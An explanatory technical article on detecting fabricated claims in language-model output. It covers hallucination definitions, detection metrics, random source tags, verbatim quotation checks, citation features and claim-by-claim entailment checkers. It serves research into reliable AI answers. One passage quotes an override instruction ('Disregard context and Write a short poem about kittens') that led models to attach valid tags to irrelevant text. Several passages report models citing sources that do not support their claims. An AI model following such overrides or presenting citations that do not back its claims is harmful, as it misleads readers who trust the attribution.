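# Detecting Fabricated Content in Generated Text with Retrieved Context, Attribution and Embedded Markers

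## What counts as fabricated and what a signal can show

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing a piece of text. Chatbots, search assistants and automatic summarizers run on such models, and all of them sometimes make claims that their sources don't support, such as an invented date, a building credited to the wrong architect, or a reference to an article that does not exist. Researchers usually call these claims hallucinations. Detection means locating them in a finished answer, down to the word if possible, before someone relies on them. A checker can compare the answer with the text the model received, look for evidence of how the model used that text, or rely on markers placed in the source or the output beforehand.

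Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds between 10,000 and 100,000 of them, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps, where w₁ is the first token and w_T the last:

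P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

A token's high probability shows that it is a typical continuation, not that the resulting assertion is true. Aboulalaâ explains this in terms of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. Training pushes a model towards calibration, but only in predicting the next token. Later training on human preferences weakens even this calibration and leaves the model overconfident.

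Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute confident errors to two causes. The first is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, their theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The second cause is that most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

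The usual way to reduce fabrication is to give the model relevant text, called context, along with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, the full input to the model, which then answers from them. Models still make errors when given context. For *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues paid annotators to mark unsupported text in 17,790 answers that six models from 2023 had written from supplied text. They found some in 43.1% of the answers, with rates from about 14% for the two OpenAI models to 66% for Mistral-7B.

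### Unsupported and false

"Hallucination" has no agreed meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also cite an earlier survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe how the term first referred to machine translations unrelated to the original sentence, then to summaries with content missing from the document, and later to any fluent statement that is false about the world. They argue that every use assumes a reference that settles what counts as true and a rule for which source to trust when sources conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and it replies that Holmes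 is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination, but a researcher who tests general knowledge might not.

When a model generates text from retrieved documents, the context is the natural reference for checking its claims. A claim is supported if the context states or implies it, even if the claim is false. A span is a continuous stretch of generated text, from one word to several sentences. A span is fabricated if it states something as fact that the context does not support or, when there is no context, that no real source supports.

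Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, offer a practical test of whether a source supports a claim. The checker first replaces words like "it" with what they refer to, so that the claim can be understood on its own. The checker then puts "According to" and the source in front of the claim and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. In an invented example, someone asks a RAG system about the Tarn Hill footbridge, and the search returns two passages.

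- Passage A: "The Tarn Hill footbridge opened on 12 May 1994 and cost £2.1 million."
- Passage B: "The Tarn Hill footbridge closed for repairs in 2011."

The system answers: "The Tarn Hill footbridge opened on 12 May 1994 and cost £2.1 million (A). Anna Reyes designed it (B). The Channel Tunnel opened the same year."

The date and the cost pass the test because passage A supports them. "According to passage B, Anna Reyes designed the Tarn Hill footbridge" fails because neither passage mentions a designer. The last sentence becomes "The Channel Tunnel opened in 1994", which is true but fails because neither passage mentions the tunnel. A sentence can also pass if its support has to be inferred. For example, a sentence stating that the bridge closed for repairs more than fifteen years after it opened would pass, although checking it requires both passages and a subtraction.

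Suppose also that someone else designed the bridge and that passage A misprints the opening date, which was really 21 May. The answer then contains at least one claim for each cell of the table.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the context** | The bridge cost £2.1 million | The bridge opened on 12 May 1994 |
| **Unsupported by the context** | The Channel Tunnel opened the same year | Anna Reyes designed the bridge |

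Both claims in the lower row are fabricated spans, because the definition considers only their relation to the passages, not whether they are true. The Channel Tunnel sentence therefore counts as fabricated even though it is true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls such additions "factual hallucinations". Niu and colleagues also count them as hallucinations, with an extra label so that users can exclude them. They do so because models often get details wrong when they write from memory, and RAG systems usually instruct models not to add facts without a reference.

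The lower row also includes claims that contradict the context. The literature calls these intrinsic hallucinations, and calls claims that only add to the context extrinsic hallucinations. A claim can contradict the context and still be true, as in an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) where a supplied document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" from that document is right about the world but unfaithful to its source. The misprinted date is the reverse case, and *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that a wrong answer can therefore have a correct citation.

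How well missing support predicts falsehood depends on how much the reference covers. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports that 26.9% of summaries by BERTS2S, a news summarizer, kept to the article, and a further 7.8% went beyond it but were accurate when checked against outside sources. So only about one in nine unfaithful summaries was true throughout. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found a much higher share of true answers among those flagged when the references were short answers to general-knowledge questions. A strict entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another, flagged 288 of 300 answers by the model Llama-3-8B, and a human annotator judged 155 of those 288 factually correct. A reference of a few words leaves nearly everything unsupported,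 so missing support is weak evidence of falsehood in that case.

The checker's instructions also affect which answers it flags. Valjakka and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge, a model that compares each answer with its reference. It flagged 110 of the factually correct Llama answers when prompted to assess faithfulness to the reference, but only 20 when prompted to assess factual correctness. Even the factual correctness criterion counts any contradiction of the reference as an error, so an answer that gave the real opening date would fail if the misprinted passage A were the reference.

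### Four questions

A signal may bear on any of four questions about a piece of text:

- Did a machine write it?
- Does the context support it?
- Did the model use the context when it wrote it?
- Is it true?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. Proof that a certain system wrote the footbridge answer would not distinguish the correct cost from the invented designer. The model may also have learned the opening date from its training data, written it from memory and attached passage A afterwards. The passage would then support the date even though the context played no part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they reserve the term "faithful citation" for a source that both supports the statement and causally influenced it. A post-rationalized citation looks the same in the text as a faithful one. A passage can also influence a statement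 without supporting it, and passage B may well have prompted the sentence about Anna Reyes simply by mentioning the bridge.

Truth is the hardest of the four to establish because someone has to consult sources outside the system. Whether the other three can be established depends on what the checker has access to. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that runs many detectors side by side, requires each detector to declare the access it needs. The wider range of signals can also be sorted by the access they require.

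| What the checker needs | Signal | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The finished text alone | Leftover software codes; references to look up | Machine origin; existence of the cited work |
| The text and the retrieved passages | Comparison of each claim with the passages | Support |
| Control of the prompt | Source tags: identifiers in the context that the model repeats beside what it takes from there | Which source the model names |
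| Control of the prompt | Markers of doubt that the model writes itself | How sure the model professes to be |
| The ability to rerun the model | Ablation: removing part of the context and measuring the change in the output | Use of the context |
| The model's internals | Attention patterns; probes, small classifiers that read internal activations | Use of the context, sometimes support |
| A watermark key | Watermark: a statistical pattern in word choice | Machine origin |

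A teacher with a printed essay has only the information in the first row. A company that rents a model over the internet controls the prompt and can rerun it, but usually cannot inspect the model's internals. Using another model's internals instead helps only in part. Parchiev and colleagues had no access to the models that wrote the RAGTruth answers, so they fed the answers to a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and trained probes on its activations. The probes helped assess whether the answers were supported, but could not have shown what information the original models used. For a similar reason, the team left out measures of the original models' uncertainty.

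### Measures of reliability

Precision is the share of flagged items that are fabricated, and recall is the share of fabricated items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. With TP for fabricated items flagged, FN for fabricated items missed, FP for sound items flagged and TN for sound items passed:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  
recall = TP / (TP + FN)  
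false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The strict entailment model shows how a detector can achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything, though its target here is factual error rather than fabrication. Of the 300 Llama answers, 134 contained an error, and the model flagged 133 of them, a recall of 99%. But it also flagged 155 of the 166 correct answers, a false positive rate of 93%, so its precision was 133/288, or 46%.

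Many detectors produce a score, and the user picks the threshold above which to flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how good the scores are without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random fabricated item above a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are fabricated, but precision and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) do. One of the SIRIN probes had almost the same AUROC on RAGTruth's question-answering task (0.869) as on its task of writing business descriptions from data (0.853), yet its F1 was 0.61 for question answering and 0.84 for the descriptions. The base rate is the likely reason, since annotators found fabrications in 29.1% of the question-answering responses and 68.6% of the descriptions.

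To score the location of a fabrication, researchers count characters. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, define a span by its start and end positions and treat all flagged characters as one set. If G is the set of characters that annotators marked and D the set that the detector flagged, then:

precision = |D ∩ G| / |D|  
recall = |D ∩ G| / |G|  
span F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

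In the footbridge answer, annotators who judge by support mark "Anna Reyes designed it" (22 characters, with spaces) and "The Channel Tunnel opened the same year" (39), a total of 61 characters. Suppose a detector correctly flags the designer sentence and wrongly flags "£2.1 million" (12), a total of 34. The overlap is 22 characters, so precision is 22/34 = 0.65, recall is 22/61 = 0.36, and span F1 is 0.46. Recall is below one half, even though the detector found one of the two fabrications, because the one it missed was longer.

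Because the measure counts characters, it is sensitive to small boundary errors on short spans. Dong and colleagues note that a boundary one token out can cut F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. Human annotators also disagree on boundaries. In RAGTruth, the two annotators of each answer were consistent on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Fabricated characters are also far rarer than answers that contain a fabrication. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, report that they make up 5.4% of the text in the question-answering test set. Scores for whole answers therefore cannot be compared with scores for spans. On RAGTruth, the detector that Dong and colleagues trained reaches an F1 of 0.848 for identifying answers that contain a fabrication and 0.633 for marking the fabricated words.

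## Tagging the source text before the model answers

Source tags are identifiers in the context that a model repeats in its answer. Software can check the answer by comparing its tags with those in the prompt, which takes little compute and requires neither a second model nor access to the first one's internals. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023) tested this method in *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts* and reported that it eliminated hallucinations with "98.88% effectiveness", but their experiment supports a much narrower claim.

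### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. A program generates a unique four-digit number for each sentence of the context and inserts it at the end of the sentence, in the form "(source 3626)".
2. The prompt combines the tagged context with a question that ends "Provide details and include sources in the answer." In earlier trials, the team had found that this wording led models to repeat any tags present, or else to attempt citations of their own.
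3. A program looks for tags in the answer and compares them with the tags in the context. The answer counts as correct if at least one matches.
4. A search pattern deletes the tags, so that the reader sees ordinary prose.

In the footbridge example, the sentence in passage A might receive the tag 3817 and the sentence in passage B the tag 6042. The system would then answer: "The Tarn Hill footbridge opened on 12 May 1994 and cost £2.1 million (source 3817). Anna Reyes designed it (source 6042). The Channel Tunnel opened the same year." This answer passes because one matching tag is enough. A stricter program that checked each sentence would detect that the tunnel sentence has no tag, but it would still pass the sentence naming the invented designer.

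### The experiment

Feldman and colleagues took their contexts from summaries of Wikipedia articles on six subjects, including France, chess and continents, and from a book by Feldman published in May 2023, too late to be in any of the models' training data. They tested seven OpenAI models, ranging from curie-instruct-beta to GPT-4, and collected 3,430 prompt-response pairs, half of them with context. Of the 1,715 pairs with context, 245 had a context that matched the question and 1,470 had one about a different subject. These totals fit a design in which each model answered 35 questions with each of seven contexts.

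Without context there are no tags to check, so the team estimated fabrication by testing whether web addresses worked. A program requested each address and counted it as good if the server reported success within two seconds.

| | Without context | With tagged context |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-response pairs | 1,715 | 1,715 |
| URLs in the answers | 2,445 | 48 |
| URLs that worked | 840 | 12 |
| URLs that failed | 1,605 | 36 |
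| Share that failed | 66% | 75% |

With context, the models almost stopped writing URLs, but the few they did write were no more reliable than before. The prompt still asked for sources, and the models could now cite the tags instead. The drop therefore shows a change in what the models cited and is weak evidence about the accuracy of their prose. Failed links are also an imperfect measure of fabrication, since a real page on a slow server counts as fabricated and a working page may be unrelated to the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that current systems still fabricate 3% to 13% of URLs, even with web search.

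Of the 245 answers with a relevant context, 244 contained at least one valid tag. The exception came from an older model, davinci-instruct-beta, which had only one sentence of context for a question about how continents form and break up. Only one of the 1,470 answers with a mismatched context contained tags. In these cases, the models usually replied that the context did not match the question.

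Tags therefore appeared when the context was on the right subject and were almost absent when it was not. But a text about continents is obviously irrelevant to chess. RAG systems more often retrieve a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the requested fact, such as passage B, which doesn't name the bridge's designer. The experiment did not include such cases as a separate condition.

### The 98.88% figure

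The abstract gives 98.88% and the body of the paper 99.88%. The abstract's figure is probably a misprint, because the calculation in the body is:

1 − 2/1,605 = 99.88%

The figure of 1,605 counts failed URLs in answers without context, while the figure of 2 counts one answer with no tag and one mismatched answer that had tags. The calculation therefore compares failed URLs with tag errors. Counting failed URLs in both conditions gives 1,605 against 36, a reduction of 97.8%. Of the relevant-context answers, 244 of 245 (99.6%) had a valid tag. None of these percentages measures how many claims were fabricated, because the scoring never compared a claim with the sentence whose tag it carried.

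Requiring only one match per answer also hides errors in individual tags. Suppose a quarter of all tags were invalid, each answer had four tags, and the errors were independent. The share of answers with at least one valid tag would be 1 − 0.25⁴, which is also 99.6%.

Feldman and colleagues report two cases in which an answer carried valid tags although the context had nothing to do with the request. In the first, they asked GPT-4 how a queen moves in chess and supplied the context about continents. The model correctly replied that the context did not contain this information, then outlined what the context did cover and listed 16 tags from it. In the second, they added the instruction "Disregard context and Write a short poem about kittens" to a tagged context. This reliably produced poems about kittens with a valid tag on each line. They also warn that tags offer no protection when the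 context is wrong. For example, the misprinted opening date of the footbridge would carry a valid tag.

### What a returned tag proves

Random tags are hard to guess. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers from 1000 to 9999. If a context has 16 tags, the number in the chess answer, the probability that a random guess matches one of them is:

16 / 9,000 ≈ 0.18%

A guessed tag has a 16/9,000 chance of matching, or about one in 560. With ten guesses, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − 16/9,000)¹⁰, or 1.8%. The chance that four guesses all match, as they would have to in a four-line poem with a tag on every line, is about one in 100 billion. A valid random tag is therefore very strong evidence that the model copied it from the prompt.

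Passages numbered [1] to [5] provide almost no such evidence, because every number in that range is valid and a model that adds footnote numbers by default will start with [1]. Sequential numbers also hide copying errors, since a model that writes [4] instead of [3] still cites a real passage. With a tag like 3817, a one-digit error will almost certainly match nothing in the context, so the software will catch it.

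However, the calculation only rules out guessing. The model has the tags in its prompt and can copy any of them beside any sentence, as it did in the poem. A returned tag proves only that the model had the tagged text in its prompt and named that source. The source may not support the sentence, the model may not have used it to write the sentence, and the sentence may be false.

An invalid tag proves that the citation is wrong, though another part of the context may still support the sentence. A missing tag shows only that the sentence has no cited source, which is a reason to check it. In the footbridge answer, the missing tag would lead the checker to the mention of the Channel Tunnel.

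### Choosing the unit and the identifier

OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, compares three sizes of citable unit. Citing a whole document is imprecise, and citing a range of lines is exact but harder for the model. The guide recommends blocks, such as a paragraph or a retrieved passage, for most systems. Smaller units give the reader less text to check, but a claim may need several tags. For example, the claim that the footbridge closed for repairs more than fifteen years after it opened needs both tags 3817 and 6042, and a checker who looked up only one would find the claim unsupported.

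The guide also recommends keeping each source's identifier the same across runs and using a format close to the one OpenAI's models saw in training, with identifiers such as "turn0file1". It warns that unfamiliar formats cause citation errors, especially when the model can do little reasoning or the task is hard. Identifiers like "turn0file1" are easy to guess, so a developer who follows this advice loses some of the evidence that random tags provide. As a compromise, the developer could put a random number inside the familiar format, such as "block3817", and keep a table that links it to a permanent identifier. The guide gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much this would reduce reliability.

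The programming library citeformer makes invalid identifiers impossible by restricting each citation to a number from 1 to N, where N is the number of sources. This also removes the only error that a tag check can detect. If the model cites anything, it must output a valid number, even when it can't identify where the claim came from.

If a model puts all its tags at the end of a paragraph, the software cannot tell which sentence each one belongs to. OpenAI's sample prompts therefore include an instruction not to group all citations at the end of a response. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes an interface that avoids the problem by returning each source identifier with the start and end positions of the words it covers in the answer. In one example, the citation covers only the words "Emperor penguins" in a sentence about the tallest penguins.

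### Adding an exact quotation

A stricter check requires the model to return an exact quotation from the source along with the tag. Software then searches for the quotation in the tagged passage. If the model claims that Anna Reyes designed the footbridge and supports this with the quotation "designed by Anna Reyes", the search fails because those words are not in passage B. But if it quotes "The Tarn Hill footbridge closed for repairs in 2011", which is in the passage, the search succeeds even though the quotation does not mention a designer.

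The software has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept a quotation if it satisfies one of three rules:

- It matches the source character for character.
- It matches after the software has standardized capitals, spaces, dashes and quotation marks and removed reference numbers and list bullets.
- It contains an ellipsis, and the fragments on either side appear in the source in the same order. The software ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, and at least two must remain.

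The ellipsis rule can let through a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. If a source stated "Aspirin is not recommended for this group", the quotation "Aspirin is … recommended for this group" would pass. In the study, only 7.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's quotations depended on this rule, and about 2% or less of every other model's.

The study tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about four clinical guidelines. All the models received the same retrieved sections, with instructions to follow each claim with a section identifier and a short verbatim quotation. A quotation passed only if the software found it in the section the model cited, so the test checked both the identifier and the wording. A judge model then decided whether the quotations fully supported each claim. In a sample of 70 cases, it agreed with one human annotator on 91% and with another on 89%.

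| Model | Quotations found in the cited section | Claims with at least one such quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 78.8% | 55.2% | 21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
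| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

For 11 of the 14 models, at least 94% of quotations passed. Their identifiers must have been valid at least as often, since a quotation with a wrong identifier would normally fail. The other three, all small models, are the last three in the table. This measure is stricter than the one-match rule of Feldman and colleagues because it counts individual citations. However, the conditions were favourable because the questions were written from the guidelines and designed to be answerable from them.

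A genuine quotation may not fully support the claim it is attached to, as the last column shows. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported taking aspirin but did not mention the twelfth week.

Most of these gaps were not fabrications. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a model search the retrieved sections for the missing evidence, and it found a passage in 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 cases. With these passages added, 85% of Claude Opus 5's claims had support in the context. A checker who flagged every claim that went beyond its quotation would therefore mostly flag sound claims with too little quoted evidence. The prompt was partly at fault because it asked for a short passage. When the team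 asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points.

### When models misquote

A quotation can fail the check even if the model didn't invent its content. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes systems that extracted parents' concerns from interviews to help write education plans for their children. The prompt asked for the parents' own words but didn't explicitly require exact quotations. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's quotations and 41% of Gemini 3 Flash's appeared word for word in the transcript, against 95% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Ignoring punctuation raised both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to 59%. GPT-5.4 scored 97% in the clinical study. That study involved a different language and task, and this test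 used only ten transcripts, but the gap suggests that developers who plan to check quotations should explicitly require exact wording.

Smaller models misquote more often. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark in which models pick out the words that express an emotion, found that three small models returned passages that were not in the text 12% to 16% of the time. The rate was 5% or less for models prompted to highlight the passages.

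Long random strings are even harder to copy. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with four to eight billion parameters. The models exactly reproduced long random strings resembling encryption keys in only 43% to 67% of cases. In one failure, a single capital P came out lowercase. On contract clauses, the three models scored 6% to 19%, while the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 56%.

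The contract test is stricter than a quotation check. The model had to find the right clause, copy all of it, stop at the right point and put the result into a structured format. A correct but incomplete copy fails, even though a search for the quoted words would find them in the contract. Additional training on the task raised the three small models' scores on contracts to between 90% and 99%, so their earlier low scores do not reflect a fixed limit on copying.

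Models also copy long lists of numbers less accurately than short ones. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), models copied lists into program code, and the average share of numbers that appeared correctly fell from 63% for lists of 100 to 16% for lists of 300 and 7% for lists of 500. None of these tests used four-digit tags, but the results support using short identifiers and short quotations.

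The output format may matter too. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) reports nine exact copies out of nine when the copied text was between marker lines, and none out of nine when the same text was in quotation marks or in JSON, a structured data format. Nine cases from one system are only weak evidence, but they are a reason to test the format before relying on the check.

### Letting software insert the quotation

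A system can eliminate copying errors by taking the quotations it displays directly from the source documents instead of from the model's output. *Deterministic Quoting* (Yeung, 2024) describes such a system. Software divides the documents into paragraph-sized pieces and gives each a unique reference string. The model writes its answer and includes the reference string for each piece to be quoted. The software discards any quotation the model has written, looks up each string and inserts the original text in a blue box. If a string matches nothing, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

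In a preliminary test with 60 cases, all the text in the blue boxes was genuine. The rate of hallucinations outside the boxes was 2%, compared with 12% for an ordinary RAG system, but that is a difference of only about six cases. The quoted passage was relevant in 92% of cases. In the rest, it was genuine but did not help answer the question.

Model providers now offer similar systems ready-made. Anthropic's *Citations* documents one such feature for its Claude models. Software first divides plain text and PDF documents into sentences, though developers who want larger units can supply their own blocks. The model marks its citations in an internal format, and software converts each one into a document number and a position, then extracts the text at that position. Willison (2025) tried the feature at launch and observed in *Anthropic's new Citations API* that it handles the difficult parts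 of building a system like Yeung's.

An earlier version of the documentation described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the supplied documents. The current version omits that sentence, although a separate guide from Anthropic also rules out citations to documents or locations that the developer did not provide. The interface doesn't guarantee that every fact will have a citation, so the current documentation recommends that developers who extract several facts from a document check that each has at least one. It also warns that a prompt asking for only JSON may produce few or no citations.

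The evidence that the feature helps comes mainly from Anthropic and its customers. In Anthropic's launch announcement (2025), the head of Endex, which builds software for financial firms, reported that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two kinds of error, and the announcement does not include Endex's method for measuring them.

A valid pointer guarantees only that the cited text exists. If the system cites passage B for the claim about Anna Reyes, the software will display the real sentence about the 2011 repairs. A reader who checks that sentence will see that it does not mention a designer, but a program that only counts valid pointers will accept the claim.

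## Checking each claim against the retrieved text

A claim can have a valid tag or a genuine quotation even if the context doesn't support it. A checker therefore has to compare the claim's meaning with the content of the retrieved passages. It can use all of them, not just the one the answer cites.

### The procedure

The check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Replace pronouns and phrases like "the same year" with what they refer to.
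3. Find the parts of the context that bear on each claim.
4. Decide whether those parts state or imply the claim.
5. Mark the characters of the answer that express an unsupported claim.

Applied to the footbridge answer, the steps give four claims.

| Words in the answer | Claim to check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tarn Hill footbridge opened on 12 May 1994 | The same | Passage A | Supported |
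| and cost £2.1 million | The Tarn Hill footbridge cost £2.1 million | Passage A | Supported |
| Anna Reyes designed it | Anna Reyes designed the Tarn Hill footbridge | None | Unsupported, 22 characters |
| The Channel Tunnel opened the same year | The Channel Tunnel opened in 1994 | None | Unsupported, 39 characters |

The misprinted opening date passes, as it should in a check of support alone.

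Sentences are the simplest unit to check, but the first sentence of the answer contains two claims. If the cost were wrong, rejecting the whole sentence would also reject the correct date. The toolkit by Parchiev and colleagues can therefore split an answer into single claims, as well as sentences, paragraphs or fixed-length windows. It then combines the scores of the pieces into one score for the answer, and the rule for combining them can change the result. Suppose a detector gives the four footbridge claims risk scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The maximum is 0.9 but the mean is 0.475, so a system that flags answers with a mean score above 0.5 would miss this one, even though half its claims are fabricated.

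Splitting a text into separate claims doesn't always improve accuracy. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models from 2024 to describe every error in a set of news summaries. The models' average F1 was 0.55 when they first split each summary into facts and checked them one by one, and 0.60 when they reasoned freely about the whole summary. Most of that gap came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single claim can also contain more than one error. In one of the paper's examples, the source reports that the police let Philips continue operating, but the summary says they ordered Amazon to stop. Labelling that claim "unsupported" does not show that both the company and the order are wrong.

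The second step matters because a checker cannot verify "Anna Reyes designed it" without knowing what "it" is. A language model can rewrite each sentence to stand alone, but this doubles the number of model calls. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the checker the preceding sentences along with the one to judge. In the paper's example, an answer introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, recommends "the former" for photography and adds "Its body is made of titanium." The checker traces "its" back through "the former" to the Stellar Pro, then finds the titanium body in the product specifications.

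Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for this task on 96,000 labelled examples. They tested it on sentences that depend on earlier ones, taken from summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was 0.914 on the interviews and 0.922 on the meetings. The next best checker of similar size scored 0.801 and 0.797. The lead was only four points on RAGTruth and less than one point on 14 benchmarks of single sentences.

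Seeing the preceding sentences accounts for only part of this advantage. A version trained and tested without them still scored 0.886 on the council meetings, nine points above the best competitor. The rest probably comes from training on data the team built the same way as the test.

For the third step, a checker can read both footbridge passages in full, but a long context may not fit into a small model. *ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a product of the software company Deepchecks whose entailment model reads only 512 tokens at a time. A search step first selects the relevant parts of the context, and the model judges the claim against those. The system reached an F1 of 0.83 at identifying RAGTruth answers that contain a fabrication. However, the search step may miss the relevant part, which makes a sound claim look unsupported.

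Matching words don't reliably show that a passage supports a claim. The claim "The Tarn Hill footbridge opened in 2011" shares its name and year with passage B, which is about repairs. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to filter out such chance matches. It compares each name, number and noun phrase with the best-matching stretch of context. It then repeats the comparison after removing the strongest piece of evidence, or after changing punctuation, capitals and spacing, and treats a match that disappears as weak. This stability test contributed more to accuracy than any other component, but it could penalize sound claims that rest on a single source. For example, the bridge's cost appears only in passage A, so a claim about it would lose its support if the method removed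 that passage.

The words "The Channel Tunnel opened in 1994" do not occur in the answer. For the last step, the software therefore has to either record which characters of the answer each rewritten claim came from, or ask the checker to quote the unsupported words from the answer and then search for them.

### Three kinds of checker

Some checkers carry out the five steps separately, but many combine several in one model. The main types are small encoders, fine-tuned judges and general models that are prompted without fine-tuning.

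An encoder is a language model that reads a text and labels it instead of continuing it. LettuceDetect, an open-source detector, uses an encoder to skip the splitting step. The encoder reads the question, passages and answer together and labels every token of the answer as supported or unsupported. Software then joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into spans. In the footbridge answer, the encoder should label every token of "Anna Reyes designed it" as unsupported, and the software should join them into one span. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a newer encoder of this type with 307 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It takes less computing power to run than a judge, but its basic version gives no reason for a label.

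The best detector that Kovács and colleagues trained is a fine-tuned judge, a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. It generates a list of unsupported spans, each quoted from the answer and labelled as a contradiction, a fabricated reference or an unsupported addition. Software then searches the answer for each quotation to find its position.

A general model can receive the same instructions without training on labelled examples. This is the easiest checker to set up, but the model has to infer what counts as unsupported from the prompt alone, and its quotations do not always match the answer word for word.

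Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models classified summaries more accurately when asked to list every error than when asked only whether the summary was consistent with its source. When asked the yes-or-no question, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed many more errors. When told that a summary contained errors, they found slightly more on average but also raised more false alarms.

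### How the test data was labelled

For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues collected 2,965 inputs of three kinds: everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, data and reviews about restaurants and nightlife venues, and news articles. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked every unsupported span in the models' answers and classified it as an evident conflict with the context, a subtle conflict, an evident addition or a subtle addition. Two people annotated each answer, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably.

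Some RAGTruth labels follow conventions that a checker could not guess. In the business data, a field such as outdoor seating is sometimes empty. If a model then wrote that the restaurant had no outdoor seating, the annotators marked the statement as fabricated, because an empty field does not mean "no". A checker trained on RAGTruth can learn this rule from examples, but a prompted model needs the rule stated in its prompt.

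*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduces PsiloQA, a dataset that also marks individual spans and covers questions based on Wikipedia in 14 languages. The team presents it as a much cheaper alternative to datasets labelled by people.

Kovács and colleagues got exact labels by inserting errors into correct answers. For code, they took real fixes to reported software bugs and had a language model propose small, plausible mistakes. A program then made each replacement, so the labels mark exactly which characters are wrong. In the command `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for example, only the invented name `set_active_device` is labeled. The team reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set and kept 2,015, about half of which contain an error. Their benchmark also includes answers about tool output, the text that programs return to a coding assistant,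 such as test results and search listings.

### Measured accuracy

Parchiev and colleagues compared all three kinds of checker on the same data. The first three numeric columns show AUROC for whole RAGTruth answers, and the last shows span F1 on the English part of PsiloQA.

| Checker | Questions | News summaries | Business descriptions | PsiloQA spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned encoder | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.796 | 0.734 |
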